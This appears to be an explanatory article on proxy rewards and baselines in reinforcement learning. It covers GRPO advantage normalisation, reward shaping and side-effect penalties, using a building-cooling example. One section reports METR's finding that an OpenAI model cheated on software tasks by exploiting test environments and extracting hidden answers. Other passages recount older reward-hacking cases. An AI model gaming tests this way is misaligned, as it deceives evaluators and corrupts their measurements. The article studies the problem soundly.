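# Baseline-relative rewards and proxy rewards for reinforcement learning agents

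## What are a proxy reward and a baseline?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. The person or organisation that chooses the score is the designer (an economist would say the principal). The designer rarely has a number that expresses exactly what the system ought to achieve, so they use a proxy reward, a number that is easy to compute and usually moves with the real goal. Designers also often measure the proxy reward relative to a baseline, such as what an older system would have scored in the same conditions. The choice of proxy or baseline can change what the trained system ends up doing.

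### Policies, rewards and returns

For example, an office building's cooling might run on an old controller with fixed rules, which uses 100 kWh of electricity on a mild day and 160 kWh on a hot one. The designer wants to replace it with an agent, meaning a system trained to maximise a reward, and gives the agent one point for every kilowatt-hour it saves compared with the old controller. The points are numbers that the training procedure uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely.

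The building's state at any moment includes the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the hour, and the number of people at their desks. The agent picks an action, such as a fan speed or a chiller setting, and the building moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, for example on the weather. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The old controller also has a known policy, which is the reference policy because the designer compares the agent with it.

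A policy that looks good this hour may look bad by evening, so the designer needs a way to add up rewards over time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return, the discounted total that a policy π collects from a reward function R, in a way that comes to this when the sum is written out:

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\big]$$

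Here s_0 and a_0 are the state and action at the first step, s_1 and a_1 those at the next, and so on. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. The factor (1 − γ) in front only rescales the sum, so that an agent earning 10 points at every step forever has a return of 10.

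The discount factor γ affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose that each step is a day, and that chilling the building tonight uses an extra 10 kWh today and saves 15 kWh tomorrow. The agent's gain from chilling is proportional to −10 + 15γ, which is positive only if γ is above two thirds. An agent with γ = 0.5 would pass up the saving even if the meter were accurate.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

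The designer of the cooling agent wants comfortable rooms and low energy use. The true reward would be a score that measured both, with the right weight on each. The agent instead trains on the electricity meter's reading, which doesn't measure comfort. Training rewards are usually narrower than what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose true reward would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other factors, many of them hard to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the stand-ins that developers of language models rely on: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests for working code.

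Made-up figures for a hot day show how the meter reading and the true reward can diverge. The comfort cost is the number of kilowatt-hours the designer would be willing to use to eliminate the discomfort.

| Policy on a hot day | Meter (kWh) | Proxy reward (160 − meter) | Comfort cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better timing of the chiller | 130 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
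| Fans slowed all afternoon | 110 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fans off from noon | 70 | 90 | 120 | −30 |

An agent that trains on the meter alone will move as far down this table as it can. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward, and every gain from the second row onwards does this. It requires neither malice nor a mistake by the agent, which is doing what the score rewards.

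Rogero recounts similar older cases. A simulated boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race, and a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective, but they worry about much more capable agents. In the building, the designers could add a thermometer reading to the score, which helps until the agent finds that it can cool the air around the thermometer and leave the rest of the floor warm.

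A reasonable proxy has to track the true reward in at least some situations. Laidlaw and colleagues require the two to correlate over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes extreme cases such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Training on that score lowers the true reward, but the score was never a reasonable stand-in for it. The meter plausibly meets the requirement, because the old controller kept the rooms comfortable while it ran the building, so a day with a lower reading was a better day.

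The designer could also reward actions instead of results. Marklund and colleagues separate objectives that evaluate outcomes from objectives that evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when a system trains to imitate a person. In the building, switching fans off usually saves power and, in an empty room, bothers nobody, so a designer who found the daily meter too slow or too noisy might award points each time the agent switches a fan off. Switching fans off is then a proxy action, an action that earns reward because it usually leads to the wanted result. The agent can also learn to switch fans off under the meter-based reward, as in the last row of the table, but there it does so because this lowers the reading. Under the action-based reward, it earns points for switching a fan off even on a day when this saves no power.

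### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered a gap between score and objective while measuring the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had not yet been released. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same testing software.

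METR's definition of cheating is close to the definition of reward hacking above. It covers runs in which the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate of the model's ability depends on how such runs are scored. METR's usual rule marks them as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them isn't neutral either, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The estimate is then 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is about five and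 a half years of forty-hour weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. The highest lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite, whose tasks, by Transformer's account, take people between a few minutes and a day. The usual rule can also err in both directions. Cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success, while a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for the ability. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

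In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer measurements than these for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks extend the range that the suite can measure, but how to score an exploit is a separate problem.

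METR was measuring the model, not training it, so its scoring rule had no effect on the model's behaviour. The same rule would have affected behaviour in training because, as Rogero observes, a model that successfully hacks its reward during training becomes more inclined to do so again. A developer whose reward counted exploits as successes would reinforce them and see the score rise.

### Three uses of a baseline

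In the cooling example, the old controller supplies the baseline, but the word "baseline" can refer to three different ways of using it in the design.

One way to use a baseline is to reward the agent only for the difference between its performance and what the old controller would have achieved. Suppose the agent uses 90 kWh on a mild day and 130 kWh on a hot one, when the old controller would have used 100 and 160. The agent performed better on the hot day, saving 30 kWh rather than 10, even though it used 40 kWh more. Subtracting the baseline removes the 60 kWh that the hotter weather would have added to the old controller's consumption. The designer has to estimate the baseline from past records or a model of the building, because both controllers can't run in the same building on the same afternoon.

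A baseline can also serve as an anchor. Here the designer leaves the score alone and charges the agent for behaving differently from the reference policy:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where R̃ is the proxy reward, D is some measure of the distance between the two policies, and λ sets the price of distance. Developers of language models do this routinely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the model on a reward estimated from people's judgements of its answers, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual safeguard as a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the trained model and the reference policy.

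Subtraction compares the agent's results with the old controller's, while an anchor penalises the agent for behaving differently. An agent that runs an entirely new schedule on a hot day and uses 160 kWh saves nothing, so subtraction gives it zero, and an anchor adds a penalty for the new schedule. Turning the fans off from noon earns 90 points under subtraction, but an anchor adds a penalty because the old controller never did this. The designer can impose that penalty without measuring comfort. Anchoring is attractive because the old controller kept people comfortable, so an agent that stays close to its behaviour probably will too. However, an anchor also penalises harmless new behaviour, such as better timing of the chiller.

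The remaining use of a baseline is as a threshold, which need not enter training. The designer checks whether the trained agent achieves more true reward than the reference policy did. If it achieves less, the designer would have done better to keep the old controller. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this threshold, and their definition is more lenient than the everyday one. Slowing the fans all afternoon is a worse policy than timing the chiller better, but it still beats the old controller by 10 points, so they would count it as a mediocre result and not a hack. Turning the fans off from noon, at −30, falls below the threshold. (Strictly, the definition compares returns over the whole run of states, so one bad afternoon is not enough to classify a policy.) The threshold is hard to apply in practice because it is a level of true reward, which the designer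 could not write down.

The threshold also does not have to be the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues, who study catastrophe, define two much cruder levels of performance. The first is the best that a policy can do with no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second is the performance of a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to those wishes, which they expect to be far worse. Their threshold for catastrophe is somewhere between the two. An agent could therefore fail Laidlaw and colleagues' test, and leave an office stuffy, without coming close to a catastrophe.

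### What a designer needs to know

The cooling agent example raises several questions. Would the agent act differently if its reward were 160 minus the meter reading instead of minus the meter reading? How closely must the meter have tracked comfort under the old controller for its reading to be worth optimising, and how much protection does an anchor add? What does the agent learn if the designer rewards it for switched-off fans?

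A heat wave raises the meter reading whatever the agent does, and the reward scheme determines whether the agent bears that risk through a lower score or the designer bears it. The baseline may also change. If the designer re-estimates it each year from recent consumption, an agent that wastes power this year can more easily show savings next year.

Economists have long studied problems like these in paying salespeople and chief executives. One of their schemes, relative performance evaluation, pays people according to how their results compare with those of a peer group. Economists designed such schemes for people who dislike effort and risk. A trained agent dislikes neither unless its designer builds that in, so it is far from obvious which of the schemes still work for agents.

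## When does subtracting a baseline change what the agent does?

Suppose the designer trains one cooling agent on minus the meter reading and another on 160 minus the meter reading. On a hot day, every policy scores 160 points more under the second reward than under the first, so the policies rank in the same order. Other baselines do change the ranking, because the agent's own actions can change the total that the designer subtracts.

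### Constants and the length of an episode

An episode is one run of a task, from a starting state to an end. If the designer subtracts a constant c at each of T steps, the discounted sum of rewards falls by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})$$

This amount is the same for all policies when every episode has the same length, but when the agent can end the episode, the episode length T and therefore the amount depend on what the agent does.

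For example, suppose the agent can finish now for 5 points or continue for ten steps at 1 point each. Without discounting, continuing is better because it earns 10 points instead of 5. If the designer subtracts a baseline of 1 point per step, continuing is worth 0 and finishing now is worth 4, so the agent finishes now.

The walkinglabs tutorial *Reward Functions* gives an example with the opposite sign. An agent in a small grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. If it also earns 0.02 points for every step and there is no time limit, it may learn to circle near the goal without entering it. Circling forever is worth 0.02/(1 − γ), which is more than the goal's 1 point when γ is above 0.98.

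A baseline can also fix this kind of problem. Suppose the cooling agent can hand the building back to the old controller at any hour, which ends the episode and its rewards. An agent whose reward is the negative of the meter reading loses points every hour it stays in control, so its best policy is to hand the building back immediately. If its reward is instead the power saved compared with the old controller, it gains points every hour it saves power. Handing the building back earns zero from then on, which is correct because the old controller saves nothing compared with itself.

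### Baselines inside the training update

Many training methods use a baseline only inside the calculation that updates the policy. A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. For a single decision in state s, that direction is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] = \sum_a R(s,a)\,\nabla \pi(a|s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

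The second step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is an average over the actions the agent takes, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. The agent tries an action, and the trainer multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes this action more likely.

Now subtract from the reward any number b(s) that may depend on the state but not on the action. The expected update changes by minus

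$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the policy can't make all of them more likely at once. If every action receives the same bonus, the bonus's effects on the policy cancel out. In a task with many steps, the same argument applies at each step, with the return from that step onwards in place of R. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The baseline may depend on the question and on everything the model has written so far, but not on the next token.

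The reason to subtract a baseline is to reduce noise in the updates. Suppose the cooling agent picks one of two chiller schedules with equal probability, and they use 130 and 132 kWh. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the first schedule, so ∇log π is +0.5 when the agent picks the first schedule and −0.5 when it picks the second. If the reward is minus the meter reading, the two possible updates are −65 and +66. Their average, +0.5, is correct, but each update is off by 65.5, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of −131, the update is +0.5 whichever schedule the agent picks.

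A bad baseline increases the noise in the updates without biasing their average. At b = −1,000, the updates are +435 and −434, which still average +0.5. So the trainer wants a baseline close to the typical reward for the state. The usual choice is the state's value, which is the policy's expected return from that state. Subtracting it leaves the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

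### Group averages in language-model training

Learning a value function for a large language model is expensive, so many developers estimate the baseline from a group of answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the model answers the same prompt G times. For a maths problem, an automatic checker marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is then

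$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The mean in this formula seems to break the rule above, because it includes the answer's own mark. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why it does no harm. Let b_i be the mean mark of the other G − 1 answers, which doesn't depend on answer i. Then

$$R_i - \text{mean} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

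Suppose three of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean reward of all eight leaves a right answer with 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. This is seven eighths of 1 − 2/7, the result of subtracting the mean of the other seven. The same factor applies to every answer in every group of eight, so including an answer's own reward in the mean only shrinks the gradient, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

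Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the standard deviation varies between prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), and the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) concludes that GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the probability that the model gets a prompt right. Training on the plain reward maximises the average of p. Under GRPO, a small gain in p has a weight of 2 on a prompt that the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 on one that it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this uneven weighting a difficulty bias.

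The new weights matter only if the model has to trade off performance on some prompts against performance on others. Davis and Recht point out that with a single prompt, or with a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, both objectives have the same best policy. But real models use one set of parameters for many prompts, and training usually stops well before they answer everything correctly.

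Bay and Yearick estimated this shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. In the limit of very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. For groups of eight, a common size, their simulation gave a smaller shift, from 14.3% to 17.0%. The division also helped the hardest quarter of the simulated prompts, which reached an average success rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without it. However, each simulated prompt had its own separate parameter, so progress on one prompt could not reduce success on the others.

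Groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong produce no update, and they make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the remaining groups, the estimated advantages are on average too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. For example, at a success rate of 10%, a right answer has a true advantage of 0.9. But a mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 and the estimated advantage of a right answer is at most 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

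Yang and colleagues report better results on five maths benchmarks after reweighting the advantages to compensate. The bias appears only when unanimous groups are excluded, since the errors average to zero over all groups. Unanimous groups have zero gradient, so ignoring them doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected gradient. Redrawing groups until each prompt has a mixed one does change how much each prompt counts. With mean subtraction alone and groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate then counts about three times as much as it otherwise would, because only about a third of its groups are mixed.

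Experiments disagree on how much the division by the standard deviation matters in practice:

- In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 0.85 on an arithmetic puzzle without the division and 0.60 with it. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it.
- *Magistral* (2025) compared normalising within each group, normalising across a small batch and not normalising at all, and found no significant difference in evaluation scores.
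- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 80 steps. Two runs without the division scored 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for the standard method, a gap no larger than the difference between the two runs. Eighty steps is also very short.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is less informative on this point than it looks. The model's wrong answers became much shorter after they modified GRPO, but they had removed two divisions at once, one by the standard deviation and one by the length of the answer. They attribute the bias toward long wrong answers to the division by length, which spreads the penalty over more tokens.

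Differences in the rewards may explain some of the disagreement. *Part I* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation destabilises training when a group's rewards are nearly identical, because the standard deviation is then tiny and the advantages become huge. With more varied rewards, the division made little difference. With graded rewards, it also hides how much the responses differ in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gap in quality is ten times larger in the first group, but the advantages are the same after the division. In a diagnostic run, the model improved faster without the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt, which should help while prompts differ in difficulty.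 The division certainly changes the objective, but whether this hurts seems to depend on the model and the reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The trainer can subtract any function of the state from the return inside the policy gradient update without biasing the gradient, but subtracting one from the reward itself can change what the agent learns to do, because the agent's actions affect which states come later.

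The earlier example of night chilling, which uses 10 kWh more today and saves 15 tomorrow, shows the difference. Suppose the old controller normally uses 100 kWh a day, and each day's baseline is what it would use that day in the building as the agent left it the night before. If the agent chills tonight, it uses 110 kWh today and scores −10. Tomorrow it uses only 85 kWh, but the old controller would also use 85 in a building that is already cool, so the agent scores 0. The agent learns not to chill, although chilling saves 5 kWh overall. This baseline would even reward an agent for saving 10 kWh today in a way that uses 15 more tomorrow, a simple case of an agent moving its own baseline.

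There is a safe way to add a function of the state to the reward. As walkinglabs recounts, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s'. The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over T steps, the added rewards come to

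$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s_0), depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. The same cancellation from any later state s lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions is unchanged.

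In the grid example, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. The agent then gets feedback at every step and no longer gains extra reward by circling. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a result by Wiewiora that this kind of shaping is equivalent to a well-chosen starting point for learning. The shaping can make training much faster or slower, but it doesn't change the best policy.

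When episodes end, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. Suppose the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between an exit worth 1 point, with potential 0, and an exit worth nothing, with potential 2. Without discounting, the shaped return is 1 for the first exit and 2 for the second, so shaping makes the worthless exit the better choice. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the cause and notes that the guarantee holds again if every episode ends in a state with zero potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that the problem also arises when episodes vary in length, since the agent may influence both where and when an episode ends.

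This also explains why subtracting a constant can change what the agent does. Subtracting c at every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(1 − γ), since γΦ − Φ = −c. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but when the agent can stop early, the leftover term depends on when it stops. Setting the final potential to zero also subtracts c for the steps the agent skipped. In the ten-step example, an agent that finishes now would end up with 5 − 10 = −5, against 0 for continuing, which restores the original gap of 5 points.

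### Paying for improvement on a reference policy

The designer can choose a potential that turns the reward into a comparison with the reference policy. Let V_ref(s) be the return that the reference policy would earn if it took over in state s. With V_ref as the potential, the expected reward plus shaping for action a is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,V_{\text{ref}}(s')\big] - V_{\text{ref}}(s) = A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$$

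This is the advantage over the reference policy. The first part is what the agent gets by taking action a and then letting the reference policy take over, and the second part is what the reference policy would have earned from the start. In a task that never ends, or one that ends in a state worth zero, the cancellation gives the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)\big]$$

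The last term is the reference policy's expected return. So an agent that receives its advantage at every step receives, in total, exactly its improvement over the reference policy. This equation is the performance-difference identity. Multiplied by the factor (1 − γ) from the definition of the return, the right-hand side is J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R). The agent can't change the reference policy's return, so the policy with the largest improvement also has the largest return.

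The identity solves the chilling problem. At γ = 0.9, the advantage of chilling tonight is −10 + 0.9 × 15 = 3.5. The agent receives all of this tonight and nothing extra tomorrow, because tomorrow it does what the old controller would do in a cool building. The faulty baseline left out tomorrow's saving because it compared only one day's consumption at a time. A simpler fix is to compare the agent each day with the old controller running in a separate building that the agent doesn't affect. The baseline is then 100 kWh on both days, and the agent scores −10 today and +15 tomorrow, which is also worth 3.5 after discounting. But rewarding the advantage gives the agent the full 3.5 tonight, so it doesn't have to learn that chilling tonight saves energy tomorrow.

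In practice the designer has to estimate V_ref. Even if the estimate is wrong, adding it as a potential leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it depends only on the state. If the designer instead trains a model to predict each action's advantage directly, errors can change the best policy, because the model may overestimate one action's advantage and underestimate another's in the same state, and nothing cancels these errors.

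The reference policy must also differ from the policy in training for the extra signal to be useful. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward language models for individual reasoning steps. They observe that adding a model's own advantages to the reward for the final answer gives the same update as using that reward alone. Policy gradient methods already compute those advantages.

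These results hold for whatever reward the designer starts with, so they don't protect the designer from a bad proxy. An agent that switches the fans off from noon on a hot day still uses 90 kWh less than the old controller, and the agent is rewarded for all 90 kWh even when the baseline is constructed perfectly.

### Difference rewards for teams of agents

Suppose each of the building's ten floors has its own agent, and all ten receive the saving on the shared meter. On a day when the building saves 30 kWh, the agent on the third floor can't tell whether it contributed 2 kWh or 20. A difference reward compares the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently:

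$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

Here G is the team's result, a_i is the action of agent i, a_{-i} is the actions of all the other agents, and d_i is a fixed default action, such as what the old controller would have done on that floor. If the building would have saved 28 kWh with the old controller on the third floor, that floor's agent gets a reward of 2. If the agent had chosen a worse action that lowered the total from 30 to 29, it would have got 1. The 28 is the same in both cases, so any change in the agent's action that raises its reward raises the team's result by the same amount. Subtracting the 28 also removes most of the variation caused by the other floors. However, the designer needs a model of the building to calculate it.

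The idea goes back to Wolpert and Tumer (2001). COMA (Foerster et al., 2018) replaces the fixed default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions constant. In both versions, the subtracted term does not depend on the action the agent actually took.

Subtracting a baseline can change what an agent does if the agent's actions affect the baseline. Suppose the designer rewards each floor's agent with that floor's saving minus the average saving of the other floors. If the floors share a supply of chilled water, the third floor's agent can increase its reward by using more than it needs, because the other floors then save less. The scheme therefore gives agents that should cooperate a reason to compete.

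Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found the same problem in the training of language models. Developers sometimes add a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group, so that the model keeps producing varied answers. An answer's reward then depends on the rest of its group, and subtracting the group mean is no longer harmless. The correct gradient counts an answer's effect on the other answers' rewards with a weight of +1. In a group of K answers, GRPO counts it with a weight of −1/(K − 1), so an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the others. (Gao and colleagues analyse the version without the standard deviation first, so the subtraction alone is responsible.)

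With two answers, both receive the same bonus for being different from each other, so the group mean includes that bonus and subtracting the mean removes it completely. With four answers, a third of the bonus's proper weight remains, and with eight, three sevenths. Tripling the bonus would correct the case of four answers if the bonus depends only on how different two answers are. No multiplier helps with two answers, and a multiplier generally can't correct bonuses that also depend on the quality of the answer.

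Gao and colleagues' correction is a difference reward, which credits each answer with the change it makes to its group's average reward. They tested it on survey questions, where a 9-billion-parameter model had to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49, as the model collapsed onto the most common opinion, while the corrected method lowered it to 0.08. The correction isn't needed for ordinary right-or-wrong marks, where one answer's mark doesn't depend on the others.

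### Percentages behave differently from differences

Designers often report savings as percentages, but rewarding the agent for percentage savings can lead it to save less energy. Suppose the agent can make an effort on only one of two days. On the mild day, it could save 10% of the old controller's 100 kWh, which is 10 kWh. On the hot day, it could save 8% of 160 kWh, which is 12.8 kWh.

| Effort on | Saving (kWh) | Saving that day (%) | Saving over both days (%) |
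|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 10 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Hot day | 12.8 | 8 | 4.9 |

An agent that earns a point per kilowatt-hour works on the hot day, while an agent that earns a point per percent works on the mild day. Both baselines are fixed, since neither agent influences the weather or the old controller. The agents choose different days because dividing by the baseline makes each kilowatt-hour worth 1.6 times as much on the mild day as on the hot one. Dividing by the standard deviation likewise gives some prompts more weight than others.

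If the days did not compete for effort, rewarding percentage savings would be harmless, because dividing all of one day's savings by a constant such as 100 can't change which policy is best on that day. Even without a limit on effort, training often creates competition because a single set of parameters usually controls behaviour in every state. Small baselines make the distortion worse. On a cool spring day when the old controller uses 2 kWh, an agent that saves 1 kWh scores 50%.

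(Paying only for savings above a threshold is neither a plain difference nor a ratio, and it also affects how much risk the agent takes.)

A designer who wants to work in percentages can divide the total saving by the total baseline, as in the last column of the table. The denominator is then 260 kWh whichever day the agent chooses, so choosing the hot day again earns the most reward.

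## What happens when the baseline is a state of the world?

The baselines so far have been numbers, such as the 160 kWh that the old controller uses on a hot day. An agent can do harm that such a number doesn't reflect. Suppose the cooling agent saves power by switching the chiller on and off so often that the compressor wears out within a year. The meter doesn't measure wear, and the designer didn't think of it. Such harm is a side effect, an unnecessary change to the world that the agent causes while doing its task.

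The designer could add a penalty for worn compressors, then one for burst pipes, and would probably always be one harm behind. A more general approach is to charge the agent for changing the world at all. This requires a baseline state, meaning the state that the world is supposed to be in apart from the agent's changes. (An anchor, by contrast, charges the agent for behaving differently from a reference policy, whatever the effect on the world.)

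### The penalty and how to measure deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the agent's action, s'_{t+1} is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures the deviation between the two, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages deviations without forbidding them, because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. At a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

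One way to define d is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let ρ(x, y), the reachability of state y from state x, be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best route takes. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if the agent can never reach y. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is the probability of ever reaching y. The unreachability measure is 1 − ρ(s, s').

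Unreachability can't distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one. Suppose a room has two vases and nothing else matters, so there are four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. If both vases are intact in the baseline state, unreachability is 1 after the agent breaks one vase and still 1 after it breaks the other, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the second.

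Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s', y) - \rho(s, y),\, 0\big)$$

Without discounting, an agent with two intact vases can reach all four states. After it breaks one, it can reach two, so the deviation is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 0.75.

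Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at how much reward the agent could still earn rather than which states it could still reach. The designer picks a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the return of the best policy for the reward function r from state s. In the notation above, the attainable utility measure is

$$d_{AU}(s, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

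The full method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a scaled version of this from the task reward. The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble the true reward, so Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve at once, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. Five random functions were enough in their experiments, which supports the idea at least on small boards.

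Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both losses and gains. A designer could use either rule with either measure.

### Three baselines

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the world changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. Once the sushi is gone, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the person's meal. The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which the agent prevents a change it should have left alone. A cooling agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop a technician from replacing an old pump.

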